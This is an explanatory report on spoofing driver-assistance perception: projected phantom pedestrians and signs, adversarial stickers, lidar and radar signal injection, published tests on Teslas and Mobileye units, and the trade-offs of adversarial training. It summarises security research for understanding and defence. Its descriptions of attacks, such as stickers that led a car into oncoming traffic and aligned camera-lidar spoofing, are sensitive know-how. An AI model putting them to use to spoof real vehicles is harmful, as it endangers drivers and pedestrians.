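# Protecting driver-assistance systems from spoofed perception without adversarial training data

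## How driver assistance sees the road, and what spoofing it means

A driver-assistance system steers, brakes, accelerates or warns the driver, who remains responsible for the car. Its software turns readings from sensors, mainly cameras, into a description of the road, such as a car ahead, a pedestrian, a lane line or a speed limit. Spoofing is changing the scene, or the signal that reaches a sensor, so that the system reports something false. For example, a projector can cast an image of a pedestrian onto an empty road and make the system report a real one, and a few stickers on a stop sign can make the system miss it.

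A standard defence in machine learning is adversarial training, in which engineers alter inputs to fool the model, label them with the correct answers, and train the model on them. But engineers cannot collect examples of an attack that nobody has thought of yet. This is why there is interest in defences that rely on better sensors or a different system design instead of such examples.

### What the systems do

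SAE International, an engineering body, publishes the scale the car industry uses to rank driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Levels 0 through 2, the human is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, according to the chart in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from the education campaign PAVE.

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision ahead is imminent. It belongs to Level 0, together with blind-spot and lane-departure warnings, though people often place it in Level 2. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes it from driving automation because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. Adaptive cruise control keeps the car at a distance the driver has chosen from the vehicle in front. Lane centring, as AAA and Consumer Reports' *Clearing the Confusion* (2022)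 defines it, gives continuous steering support to keep the car near the middle of its lane. Either feature alone is Level 1, and both together are Level 2. SAE treats lane keeping assistance as momentary and excludes it from driving automation, but NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists it with adaptive cruise control as an example of continuous assistance.

Traffic sign recognition reads speed limits and stop signs with a camera behind the windscreen. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found direct evidence of this feature in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. Some cars only show the sign to the driver, while others, including Teslas, can act on it. The same fake sign can therefore display a wrong icon in one car and make another stop suddenly.

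### From one frame to the brakes

A camera captures colour, lettering and shape in fine detail, but its image is flat, so the software has to infer distance. A radar sends out radio waves in short sweeps of changing frequency and compares them with the returning waves to measure an object's distance and its speed toward or away from the car. Radar works in fog and rain, but it resolves angle and shape poorly. A lidar fires infrared laser pulses and uses their echoes to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 metres away.

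*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how these systems usually process a camera frame, such as one showing a slower car ahead on a motorway. A neural network, a model that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, finds the lead vehicle in the image and estimates its distance and relative speed. If the car also has radar, the system combines the camera and radar readings into one description, a step called fusion. It usually does this with a Kalman filter, which weighs noisy measurements against each other and against a prediction. Tracking links the detection to those in earlier frames, so that the system follows one car over time. A planner generates several possible speed curves, the system selects the one with the lowest speed and risk, and a controller converts it into throttle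 or brake.

Emergency braking uses a simpler calculation, the time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, built a simulated version from published guidelines. With the car's own speed *v* in metres per second, braking starts at 90% of full force when the time to collision falls below *v*/3.8 seconds, rises to 95% below *v*/5.8 and reaches full force below *v*/9.8. At 50 miles per hour, these thresholds are about 5.9, 3.9 and 2.3 seconds.

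At 50 miles per hour, a car travels 51 metres in 2.3 seconds, so a false pedestrian standing still 50 metres ahead calls for full braking. Spoofing can also prevent emergency braking without hiding the vehicle ahead. If a car doing 50 is 40 metres behind one doing 30, the true time to collision is 4.5 seconds and the brakes should already be on. If a pattern on the lead car makes the model estimate the gap at 55 metres, the calculated time becomes 6.2 seconds and emergency braking does not start. Chen and colleagues included a 15-metre error among those they injected, based on earlier attacks.

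Whether emergency braking catches such an error depends on where it gets its distance estimate. Chen and colleagues note that in some cars it uses the same model that made the error, in others it has its own sensor, and certain vehicles switch it off while the assistance system is engaged. The driver may also catch the error, and their simulation allows 2.5 seconds for the driver to react, during which a car at 50 miles per hour covers 56 metres.

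Some systems use a single network instead of separate stages. Openpilot, open-source software from Comma.ai that owners install in their own cars, uses one to predict lane lines, lead vehicles and other planning information directly from camera images. This leaves engineers fewer places to insert a check between the camera and the brakes.

A false reading does harm only if it gets through every stage from the sensor to the car's controls. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, traces how a fake lead vehicle in lidar data might do so. The direct route is to place the fake so close that the car brakes at once, but creating objects within 5 metres remains difficult against modern lidars and good detectors. A longer route looks more practical. The attacker keeps a fake vehicle moving at medium range over many frames, so that the tracker accepts it as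 a continuous object and the prediction module forecasts that it will enter the car's path. The planner then brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision. These routes are expert judgement based on published attacks, not measurements on a car. Still, they show why a defence can work at almost any stage, and why fooling one component in a laboratory is weak evidence of danger on the road.

### Kinds of spoofing

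Some attacks put a believable fake in the scene. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) define a phantom as an image of an object, projected or shown on a screen, that a camera system mistakes for the real object. Their phantoms included a pedestrian projected on the road and a stop sign that flashed for 125 milliseconds inside a billboard advertisement. *bAdvertisement* (2022) applies the idea to print, with road signs hidden in ordinary advertisements so that passing drivers do not notice them. Other researchers use "phantom" for any false obstacle, including one in radar or lidar data.

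Unlike other attacks, phantoms exploit what the model is supposed to do rather than a weakness in it, as *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) observes of false lane lines projected onto a track. A pedestrian detector looks for the appearance of a pedestrian, which a projection reproduces, so making the detector more accurate on real pedestrians would not obviously help. Nassi and colleagues blame models that nobody trained to tell real objects from fake ones. Training on attacks is one possible response, but a system could instead check for depth and a body's radar echo, both of which a projection lacks. The system would then have to act on the result. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla's software braked for their phantoms as a precaution, although its radar and ultrasonic sensors had detected nothing.

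To make an adversarial pattern, by contrast, the attacker uses a model to compute which changes to an image push the model's output toward the wrong answer, then prints or projects the result. The pattern need not resemble any real object. A person may see a stop sign with some odd stickers on it, while the detector misses the sign.

In the remaining kind of spoofing, the attacker injects a signal into the sensor. A simple lidar receiver cannot distinguish a well-timed laser pulse from an echo off an object at the corresponding distance. Radio signals can deceive radar in a similar way, and electromagnetic interference or sound can disturb other sensors. Malicious software that alters images after the camera has taken them is not spoofing, and defending against it requires ordinary computer security.

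Each of these can be used for an appearing attack, which makes the system report an object or sign that is not there, or a hiding attack, which makes it miss one that is. The examples below draw on Nassi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception.

| | Appearing attack | Hiding attack |
|---|---|---|
| Believable fake | Projected pedestrian; stop sign on a billboard | Less natural; the nearest cases use ordinary objects, such as cardboard or a drone, to disrupt detection of a real one |
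| Adversarial pattern | Poster that the model reports as a traffic sign | Stickers that make a stop sign undetectable |
| Injected signal | Laser pulses that add a ghost vehicle to lidar data | Radio signals that make a real vehicle vanish from radar data |

Some attacks don't fit neatly into one column. Turning a 25 sign into a 65 hides one sign and creates another, and shifting a car's apparent position leaves it visible but in the wrong place. If a system remembers what it has seen, hiding a sign is also harder than faking one. Wang and colleagues point out that a fake sign then has to fool the system only once, while a real sign has to stay hidden whenever the camera could detect it.

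### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the target model. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and parameters, and can use them to compute an attack pattern directly. A grey-box attacker knows only some of this. A black-box attacker knows none of it, and can only watch what the system does or develop the attack on a substitute model.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a pattern on a publicly available substitute model and hopes that it also fools the one in the car. Wang and colleagues consider this the most realistic threat to sign recognition in cars on sale, because makers keep the software closed and no general method exists for reconstructing it. Models trained for the same task often share weaknesses, but not always, and success on academic models has been a poor predictor of success on cars. Phantoms avoid this problem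 because a picture of a pedestrian requires no knowledge of the model.

In the studies that Khan and colleagues collected, most black-box attacks target cameras, while most attacks on lidar and radar assume inside knowledge of the system. Closed software therefore protects cameras least. This evidence is limited, since only 15 of the 48 studies include any real-world testing.

An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, which is different from knowing the model, and designs the attack to pass it. If a car brakes only for objects that both camera and lidar report, such an attacker fakes both. Khan and colleagues describe projecting a pedestrian-like pattern at the camera, injecting a matching cluster of points into the lidar, and aligning the two to within roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds. The attacker needs no access to the model's internal numbers, only a rough idea of how the camera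 and lidar are positioned relative to each other. The researchers' own trial pasted pedestrians and lidar points into recorded scenes, so it tested the fusion software but not whether anyone could produce both signals on a road. Even so, a defence tested only against attackers who don't know how it works has not been tested hard.

### What would count as an answer

A defence meets the condition "without training on adversarial edge cases" if no part of it learns from spoofed inputs. No-learning defences meet it because they add only hardware or fixed rules. Examples are an optical filter and the check in openpilot's firmware, imitated by Chen and colleagues, that blocks any command to accelerate harder than 2 metres per second squared or to brake harder than 3.5. Ordinary-data defences also meet it. They add a learned part, such as a depth-estimating network that could reveal that a pedestrian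 is flat, but train it only on normal driving. Attack-trained defences learn from examples of spoofed inputs, so they do not meet the condition, even when the training changes only an added detector and not the main perception model.

It is not always clear what counts as adversarial training data. Training images with random blocks greyed out count as ordinary data, since nobody chose the blocks to fool a model. Adjusting a defence's alarm threshold until it catches test attacks comes close to training on them, though testing alone is not training. Engineers can avoid this by setting the threshold using only genuine inputs, at a chosen false positive rate (the share of genuine inputs wrongly flagged as fake). The distinction is least clear for phantoms, because ordinary road footage contains many buses and billboards with people printed on them. A model that learns from this footage to ignore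 printed people has learned something about phantoms without being trained on an attack.

"Robust" also covers several claims. The weakest is that a defence resists a list of known attacks, which tests on published attacks can support. A stronger claim is that it resists previously unseen attacks, including those of an adaptive attacker. Evidence for this can only accumulate as capable people try to break the defence and fail. The strongest claim comes from a certified defence, which has a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the output. The proof applies only within those limits, so one about patches below a certain size does not cover a larger projected pedestrian or a laser aimed at the lidar.

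Under any of these interpretations, the car still has to drive. *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on camera-based driving systems, calls for reliable performance in normal conditions as well as under attack. Performance in normal conditions matters because a car that never brakes can't be tricked into braking by a projected pedestrian, but it also won't brake for a real one.

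## What researchers have done to cars on sale

Most published attacks on driver assistance have been tested only on a model in a laboratory. A few teams have tried to fool a car or add-on unit sold to the public, and their target was usually a Tesla. Tesla's Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring, which makes it a Level 2 system. Its computer and sensors change between hardware generations, such as HW2.5 and HW3, so a result from one generation may not hold on the next.

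### Projected pedestrians and flashed signs

Nassi and colleagues ran their pedestrian test on a closed road, using a Tesla Model X (HW2.5) with its cruise control set to 18 miles per hour. As the car approached a pedestrian projected onto the road, its dashboard display showed an obstacle and it braked automatically, slowing to 14 miles per hour. They describe one such run. The car braked much less than it would in an emergency stop, and the test doesn't show what it would have done at motorway speed.

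The team then measured how briefly a stop sign could appear and still be detected. A projector running at 24 frames per second showed the sign on a white screen two metres in front of the Tesla. The sign appeared for one frame at a time in one video, two frames in the next, and so on up to a full second. The car recognised every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, which is ten frames. Shorter flashes may sometimes work too, although people often quote this 0.42 seconds as a minimum. The sample was also small. Judging by how the team built the videos, the sign appeared 15 times at ten frames and only once at the full second, unless they played the videos more than once.

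The Mobileye 630 PRO is an add-on unit with a windscreen camera and a small display. It only warns the driver, so a successful attack can display a wrong speed limit but cannot affect the brakes. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues fitted one to a Renault Captur and drove toward projected signs at about 25 kilometres per hour. Projections lasting 100 milliseconds fooled the unit, but shorter ones did not. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, a report on a conference talk by the researchers, gives about 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye and about 400 for the Tesla. At 60 kilometres per hour, a car travels about two metres in 125 milliseconds and almost seven in 400. The difference between the two Mobileye figures matters little in practice, because a driver could easily miss either flash.

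The Mobileye did reject some fakes. It ignored speed limit signs in seven wrong shapes, including a triangle and a star, and any projection less than 16 centimetres across. But it accepted signs in the wrong colours, even black and white, and it read some impossible limits as plausible ones, such as 71 as 70 and 190 as 110. Nassi and colleagues also made 20 drives for every hour of the day, by far the largest sample in any of these experiments. The attack could work at any hour, but it worked best in the evening and at night, when there is less daylight to wash out the projection. In a final demonstration, a drone carried the projector through a town and cast a 90 km/h sign near the moving car, and the unit displayed 90 although the road's limit was 30.

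An attacker can use a billboard instead of a drone to show a car a false sign. In *Attacking Tesla Model X's Autopilot Using Compromised Advertisement*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues inserted a stop sign into nine consecutive frames (500 milliseconds) of a McDonald's advertisement. They played it on a 42-inch television in the middle of a closed campus road, and a Model X of generation HW3, with Autopilot engaged, stopped in the road. Their project page gives 125 milliseconds for this sign, but the paper's figure of 500 fits their own measurements on the Tesla much better. The 125 probably applies to the Mobileye, which they also fooled with an advertisement.

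This was also a single demonstration, and the car may have stopped because the television standing in the road was itself an obstacle. The researchers attribute the stop to the sign, which the car had identified. They don't report a run with the same advertisement minus the sign, which would have shown whether the television alone was enough to stop the car.

### Stickers on the road

Steering is a more worrying target than a speed limit display. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Model S 75 with HW2.5 hardware and software version 2018.6.1. The researchers had broken into the car's computer and could see its lane-detecting network's output, which helped them design road markings to mislead it. An attacker who copied the markings would not need to break into the victim's car.

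The researchers first tried to hide a lane line from a Tesla. Patches around the left line removed it from the car's display, but even the smallest patches that worked were so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The researchers concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust against this kind of attack, and guessed that the company had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

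Faking a line was much easier. In an image from the car's camera, three small painted squares were enough for the network to detect a lane with high confidence. The researchers then put small stickers on the ground at an intersection and let the car cross it using Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function. The system treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on its right, and the car drove into the lane for oncoming traffic. The researchers don't say how many attempts this took.

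If the guess about Tesla's training is right, the two results may have the same cause. A network that has learned to complete a worn or interrupted line from a few visible pieces will resist attempts to erase the line, but it may also complete a line from pieces that somebody has stuck on the road. More such training could then make the fake lane easier to create. Tencent Keen Security Lab suggests that the car ignore any lane that leads into oncoming traffic, a remedy that needs no attack data.

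The lab also attacked a harmless feature, the automatic wipers. Most cars detect rain with an optical sensor on the windscreen, but Tesla used a camera and a neural network. The lab started the wipers by displaying a computed pattern on a television in front of the car. The researchers point out that the conventional sensor doesn't have this problem.

Altered signs can also change a car's speed. In 2020, McAfee, a computer security company, put a strip of black tape on the first digit of a 35 mph sign. As The Drive reported, a Tesla Model S with a Mobileye camera read the sign as 85 and accelerated.

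### Fake signs in a 2025 test

The most recent test on production cars suggests that sign recognition still mistakes fakes for real signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make adversarial patterns that look like street art or a logo but that a sign detector reports as a particular sign. They developed this transfer attack on open-source detectors and then tried it on two cars.

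The researchers tested cars from two leading brands, which they don't name. On a sunny afternoon, they drove past the pattern ten times in each arrangement, with the pattern either straight ahead or off to the side, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. Between passes, they moved the car away until the previous sign had cleared from its memory. The displays showed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of passes. With ten passes per arrangement, that rate would be consistent with one miss in about thirty.

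Ma and colleagues counted a pass as a success when the sign appeared on a display, so neither car is known to have slowed down. One of the cars could not recognise stop signs at all. The unnecessary stops they reported happened in a simulator, where the car stopped for a fake stop sign in all ten runs. Earlier attacks produced no stops in the same simulator, mainly because the detector only recognised those patterns at close range. In outdoor tests on an open-source detector, the new pattern worked from up to 30 metres away, compared with about 15 metres for one of the older patterns.

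The disguise is also imperfect. The team showed pictures of fake stop signs to 121 people, and 21% mistook the new pattern for a real sign. Only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life, so many drivers might find it odd, but they probably would not expect their car to obey it.

This success rate is higher than that of Wang and colleagues, who found that 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car had no effect. They were trying to hide real signs, which is harder.

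### Emergency lights

Driver-assistance systems can fail without an attacker. Between 2018 and 2021, Teslas on Autopilot ran into about 16 stationary emergency vehicles, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*. Investigators have identified driver distraction as the main cause. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) asked whether the flashing lights could also have disturbed the cameras.

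Researchers used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic fitted with blue and red emergency lights, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. They then ran four open-source object detectors on the recording. A detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards objects that score below a chosen threshold. With the lights off, the Civic's scores stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and in three of the detectors they fell below 0.4. One detector gave the car 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

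The team repeated the comparison with six other driver-assistance systems, five of them add-on camera units, and saw similar swings. They have good evidence that the lights caused the swings. In a recording of blue lights, the scores rose and fell about 1.3 times per second, matching the rhythm that a light sensor measured from the same lights. The effect was worse in the dark, where one detector's lowest score was 0.59, compared with 0.95 in bright daylight.

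None of this shows what a Tesla's own software would have done. Feldman and colleagues had no access to it, and they warn that their findings may not match the real causes of the crashes. They don't know whether any carmaker uses the detectors they tested, and carmakers may already have dealt with the problem. A dip in confidence also doesn't necessarily cause a crash. With the blue and red lights, one detector's confidence score for the car fell below 0.4 in about a fifth of the frames, but a system with that threshold would still have detected it in the other four fifths. Tracking software did not smooth out the dips in their tests, but they did not test whether a moving car would fail to detect the vehicle for long enough to hit it.

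The finding still matters for security, because an attacker could buy the same lights. The researchers got theirs from Amazon and AliExpress.

### The painted wall

In March 2025, Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, drove a Tesla on Autopilot toward a styrofoam wall painted to look like the road ahead. Tangermann reported in *Someone Else Tested Whether a Tesla Will Really Crash Into a Wall* that the car went straight through it. Phantoms usually add an object to the scene, but this was a hiding attack, in which a believable image of an empty road concealed the wall it was painted on.

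A Lexus with lidar stopped in front of the same wall, according to Carscoops. The wall was one of six tests in the video. *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025), an article on the Tesla fan site Tesla Oracle, reports that the Tesla passed three tests and the Lexus passed all six. It also reports the owners' complaint that Rober had not used Autopilot properly. Other critics objected that he should have used Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable package, which also requires a driver to supervise despite its name.

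Kyle Paul, a Tesla owner and YouTuber with a smaller channel, repeated the test with Full Self-Driving within days. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) identifies his cars as a 2022 Model Y and a 2025 Cybertruck. The Model Y had HW3 and software version 12.5.4.2. InsideEVs reports that it failed every attempt and Paul had to brake each time. The Cybertruck had the newer HW4 and version 13.2.8. MotorBiscuit reports that it stopped by itself in both of its runs, which took place in the evening.

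The Model Y runs resolve the objection about Full Self-Driving, at least for that hardware and software. The Cybertruck runs are harder to interpret because the vehicle, computer, software and light all differed from the Model Y runs, and two successes are not enough to tell which difference mattered. Better cameras may have picked up the texture of the print, the network may have learned something about flat surfaces from newer training, or the printed daytime road may have looked wrong at dusk. The Cybertruck's stops do show that a car can stop for a painted wall without lidar, since Tesla's safety features rely on vision.

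### Which results still hold

The painted wall is the only one of the older Tesla demonstrations with a known repetition on newer equipment.

| Result | Equipment in the original test | Known repetition on newer equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Car brakes for a projected pedestrian | Tesla Model X, HW2.5 | None |
| Car stops for a stop sign in an advertisement | Tesla Model X, HW3 | None |
| Unit displays a projected speed limit | Mobileye 630 PRO | None |
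| Car follows stickers into the oncoming lane | Tesla Model S, HW2.5 | None |
| Car does not brake for a painted wall | Tesla on Autopilot | HW3 with version 12.5.4.2 failed every attempt; HW4 with version 13.2.8 stopped twice |

Without repetitions of these experiments, it is unclear whether Tesla and Mobileye have fixed the weaknesses. Repeating the phantom experiment on a newer car would also test a different design. The Model X had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but its system in effect relied on the camera over them. Feldman and colleagues note that the industry has since moved toward vision systems that use neither. Such a car has no second type of sensor to check the camera against. As of October 2026, the Cybertruck result is a year and a half old, and it covers only one kind of fake.

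The 2025 sign test is stronger evidence that the general problem persists, because it used production cars and repeated passes. But the researchers withheld the brands while they disclosed the weakness to the makers, so outsiders can't yet repeat the test on the same models. Much of the other evidence comes from one university. Ben Nassi of Ben-Gurion University co-wrote the phantom studies and the emergency-light study, and independent teams have not confirmed their results on a moving car.

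The low speeds of these tests also limit what they can show. The pedestrian test was run at 18 miles per hour and the Mobileye drives at about 16. At higher speeds a camera has less time to register a brief phantom, which would make the attack harder, but a false stop would do more harm. Researchers have good reasons not to try this on a motorway, so they leave the most dangerous case to simulation.

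### What the makers say, and whether anyone has done it

In replies that Tencent Keen Security Lab published, Tesla called the stickers used in the lane test "not a real-world concern", because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. It dismissed the wiper attack because no driver would encounter a television in front of the windscreen. Pandaily's *Tencent Keen Security Lab Proves Tesla Autopilot Can be Tricked* (2019) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, nevertheless praised the lab's work in public.

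FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* quotes an outside academic, Enrique Dans of IE Business School, who largely agreed with Tesla. He compared the stickers to a booby trap and doubted that anyone could set a proper limit on what a car must withstand when people deliberately alter the road. He has a point, since someone who wants to cause a crash can also throw a rock from a bridge. But a human driver would be unlikely to follow three small stickers into oncoming traffic, and it seems fair to expect a system that steers to do as well as a human in that situation.

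Tesla's argument about the driver holds only if the driver notices the error in time. The crashes into emergency vehicles show how serious the consequences can be when the driver is distracted.

Tesla's position had changed little by 2025. When Feldman and colleagues reported their findings on emergency lights, the company thanked them but said that adversarial changes to the environment fall outside its bug bounty, the programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. NHTSA told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. Nassi and colleagues say they emailed Tesla and Mobileye about the phantoms over several months, but their project page includes no reply from either company.

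None of these studies documents a malicious attack of this kind on a public road. Tesla said in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by anything in the Keen Lab report. Nassi and colleagues wrote in their Mobileye paper, presented in 2021, that the attacks in earlier studies had not appeared in the wild, which they attributed to the attacks' complexity. Neither statement rules out later cases.

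The lack of known cases is weaker evidence against past phantom attacks than against past sticker attacks, because stickers stay on the road for the police to find, while a projection or hacked advertisement disappears. Unless the car had saved its camera footage, an investigator would have only the driver's report that the car braked for nothing. Nassi and colleagues estimate that the equipment for a phantom attack costs a few hundred dollars.

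## Training on attack examples: what it gains and where it stops

If a car brakes for a projected pedestrian, the obvious remedy is to retrain its model on many projected pedestrians labelled as fakes. Adversarial training goes further by computing new attacks throughout training, each aimed at the model's current weaknesses. It adds no parts to the car and has produced some of the best published results against attackers who know the defence, so any defence that doesn't use attack data has to be compared with it.

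### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a model until it makes few mistakes on a large set of labelled images. Adversarial training adjusts it until it makes few mistakes even when an attacker has altered each image in the most damaging way allowed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express this as a min-max problem:

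$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* is the correct answer, and *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker picks a change *δ* from a set *S* of allowed changes and adds it to the image to make the loss as large as possible. Training minimizes the average of this worst-case loss over the data *D*.

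Suppose the image is a photograph of a stop sign, and *S* allows each pixel value to change by at most 8 levels out of 255. One training step then looks like this:

1. The program calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This shows, for each pixel, whether a higher or lower value would increase the loss.
2. It moves every pixel value 2 levels in the harmful direction, so a value of 120 might become 122.
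3. It repeats this about ten times, with a fresh gradient each time. If the value that began at 120 goes past 128, the program sets it back to 128.
4. The photograph still looks like a stop sign to a person, and its label is still "stop sign". The program calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

The first three operations make up an attack called projected gradient descent:

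$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

The step size *α* is 2 levels in this example, and Π stands for setting values back to the limit. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives the rule for the last operation, in which *η* sets the size of the adjustment and *δ*\* is the change the attack found:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{*},\, y)$$

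In practice, the program averages this over a batch of images. The next training step attacks the adjusted model, so a fixed set of old attack images is a weaker substitute. Earlier methods used one-step attacks, and *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) notes that the resulting models remained vulnerable to attacks with several steps.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) extended the method to detectors, which name an object and draw a box around it. Their loss has a part for each task, and an attacker can target either one. To prepare a detector for stickers, engineers train it on much larger changes confined to a small patch.

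Mądry and colleagues point out that if the worst-case loss is close to zero, no allowed change can fool the model. But the program searches for the worst change and may miss it, so this is not a certified defence. The larger problem is that somebody has to choose *S*, the set of allowed changes, before training, and a real attacker can use changes outside it.

### Rare scenes from the road and from simulators

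Carmakers usually use "learning from data" to mean collecting unusual scenes from customers' cars. At Tesla's Autonomy Day in April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, who then led the company's AI work, described a network that reported a car with a bicycle on the back as two separate objects. Tesla collected similar images from its fleet, labelled each car and its bicycle as a single car, and retrained the network.

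This is training on ordinary data rather than adversarial training, and it works best for faults that occur often enough for the fleet to record them. Even a large fleet will record very few projected pedestrians, so engineers who want examples of such an attack have to stage or simulate it.

A simulator can produce a phantom in thousands of variations of weather, distance and light, all with exact labels. Simulated scenes count as attack data only if engineers include an attack, such as a projected moose. A scene with an actual moose at dusk is ordinary data. With either kind of data, the model may learn quirks of the simulator's graphics that do not exist on a real road, so engineers need to check good simulation results with a real projector and camera.

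### The case for more data

The strongest argument for training on attacks is that the new model runs as fast as the old one and a carmaker can send it to existing cars as a software update. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that adversarial training added no processing time per image. In its always-on mode, the paper's own defence, which runs ten varied detectors on every frame, took 13 times as long as a single detector. Another defence, which repeats the detection with parts of the image masked, took 97 times as long.

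Adversarial training also takes less computing time than it once did. Running ten attack steps for every parameter update would make training many times slower, but a variant called "free" adversarial training uses each gradient calculation for both the attack and the update. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used this variant in *PBCAT* to train a detector in 44 hours on eight consumer graphics cards. A carmaker's model would take longer to train, but carmakers have far more computing power.

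Retraining is also a natural way to fix a known fault. Tesla's lane detection was hard to blind with patches, and Tencent Keen Security Lab guessed that this was because Tesla had trained it on worn and broken lane lines.

Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify normal images. A carmaker can therefore send a more robust model to cars already on the road only if their existing computers can run it.

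### What detectors gain and lose

Researchers usually score a detector by its average precision, which rewards finding real objects and penalises reporting false ones. In the tests below, a detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough, and a perfect score is 100.

Early attempts to make detectors robust made them much less accurate on clean images. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, tested a common detector on everyday photographs. With ordinary training, it scored 80.4 on clean images and 0.1 under a faint attack on the whole image. Adversarial training raised the score under attack to about 19 but lowered the clean score to about 59. They got much better scores, about 32 under attack and 70 on clean images, by starting from a backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the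 image) that had already gone through adversarial training on a larger collection. A ten-point loss on clean images would still be hard to accept in a car, and an attacker on the road can't alter every pixel as this attack does.

PBCAT, on which Xiao Li and Xiaolin Hu also worked, trains detectors to resist printable attacks. It puts strong patches on objects and adds faint noise to the whole image. It places each patch at random within the object's box, since a fixed position would reveal where the box should be. The researchers then tested how well the detector found people under a patch attack and two kinds of adversarial clothing. The clothing patterns cover most of the body, and none appeared in training. The attacker had full knowledge of each model and computed new patterns against it.

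| Training | Clean images | Patch attack | Clothing pattern A (AdvTexture) | Clothing pattern B (AdvCaT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Patches only | Not reported | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Faint whole-image noise only (an earlier method) | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Patches and noise (PBCAT) | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

These results make it hard to claim that adversarial training only protects against the attacks used in training. PBCAT lost less than one point on clean images and still detected many of the people whose clothing made them almost invisible to the ordinary model. Ten defences that did not use adversarial training, most of which filter suspicious regions or features, scored 6 or less against both kinds of clothing. This shows how badly a plausible filter can fail against an adaptive attacker, but it isn't a clean comparison between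 using attack data and using none, because many of those defences do learn from examples of patches.

The second row of the table shows how much the training recipe matters. A model trained only on patches did no better against the patch attack than one that had never seen a patch. Bigger patches did not solve the problem either, and the largest ones Li and colleagues tried made the detector worse against all three attacks, possibly because they covered too much of the object for the detector to learn anything.

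The protection also varied with the type of detector. On a newer design, PBCAT scored only 16.8 against pattern A, and on another it scored 26.0 against pattern B. The team left out the YOLO family, which many real-time systems use, because nobody had published a suitable backbone for it. Most tests took place on a computer. In four videos of people wearing the clothing, the trained detector found them in most frames.

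Wu and colleagues tested a small YOLO detector on road objects. They compared an ordinary version with one trained on patches attached to stop signs. An attack counted as a success if the detector missed the object, mislabeled it or put the box in the wrong place.

| Attack | Success against ordinary model | Success against model trained on stop-sign patches |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on a stop sign (RP2) | 70.1% | 15.3% |
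| Wide patch near a traffic light | 72.9% | 48.3% |
| Patch in a fixed position on a car | 91.3% | 61.4% |
| Rectangular patch on a person | 68.5% | 67.6% |
| Square patch on a person | 58.7% | 64.6% |

The training worked well for stop signs, including on a private road, where the researchers drove a camera toward a real sign with a printed patch. It helped somewhat with cars and traffic lights but not with people. It also protected stop signs less well when the attack used a faint, semi-transparent overlay instead of a solid patch. A carmaker could train on people, cars and traffic lights too, but it would still have to anticipate the overlay to train against it.

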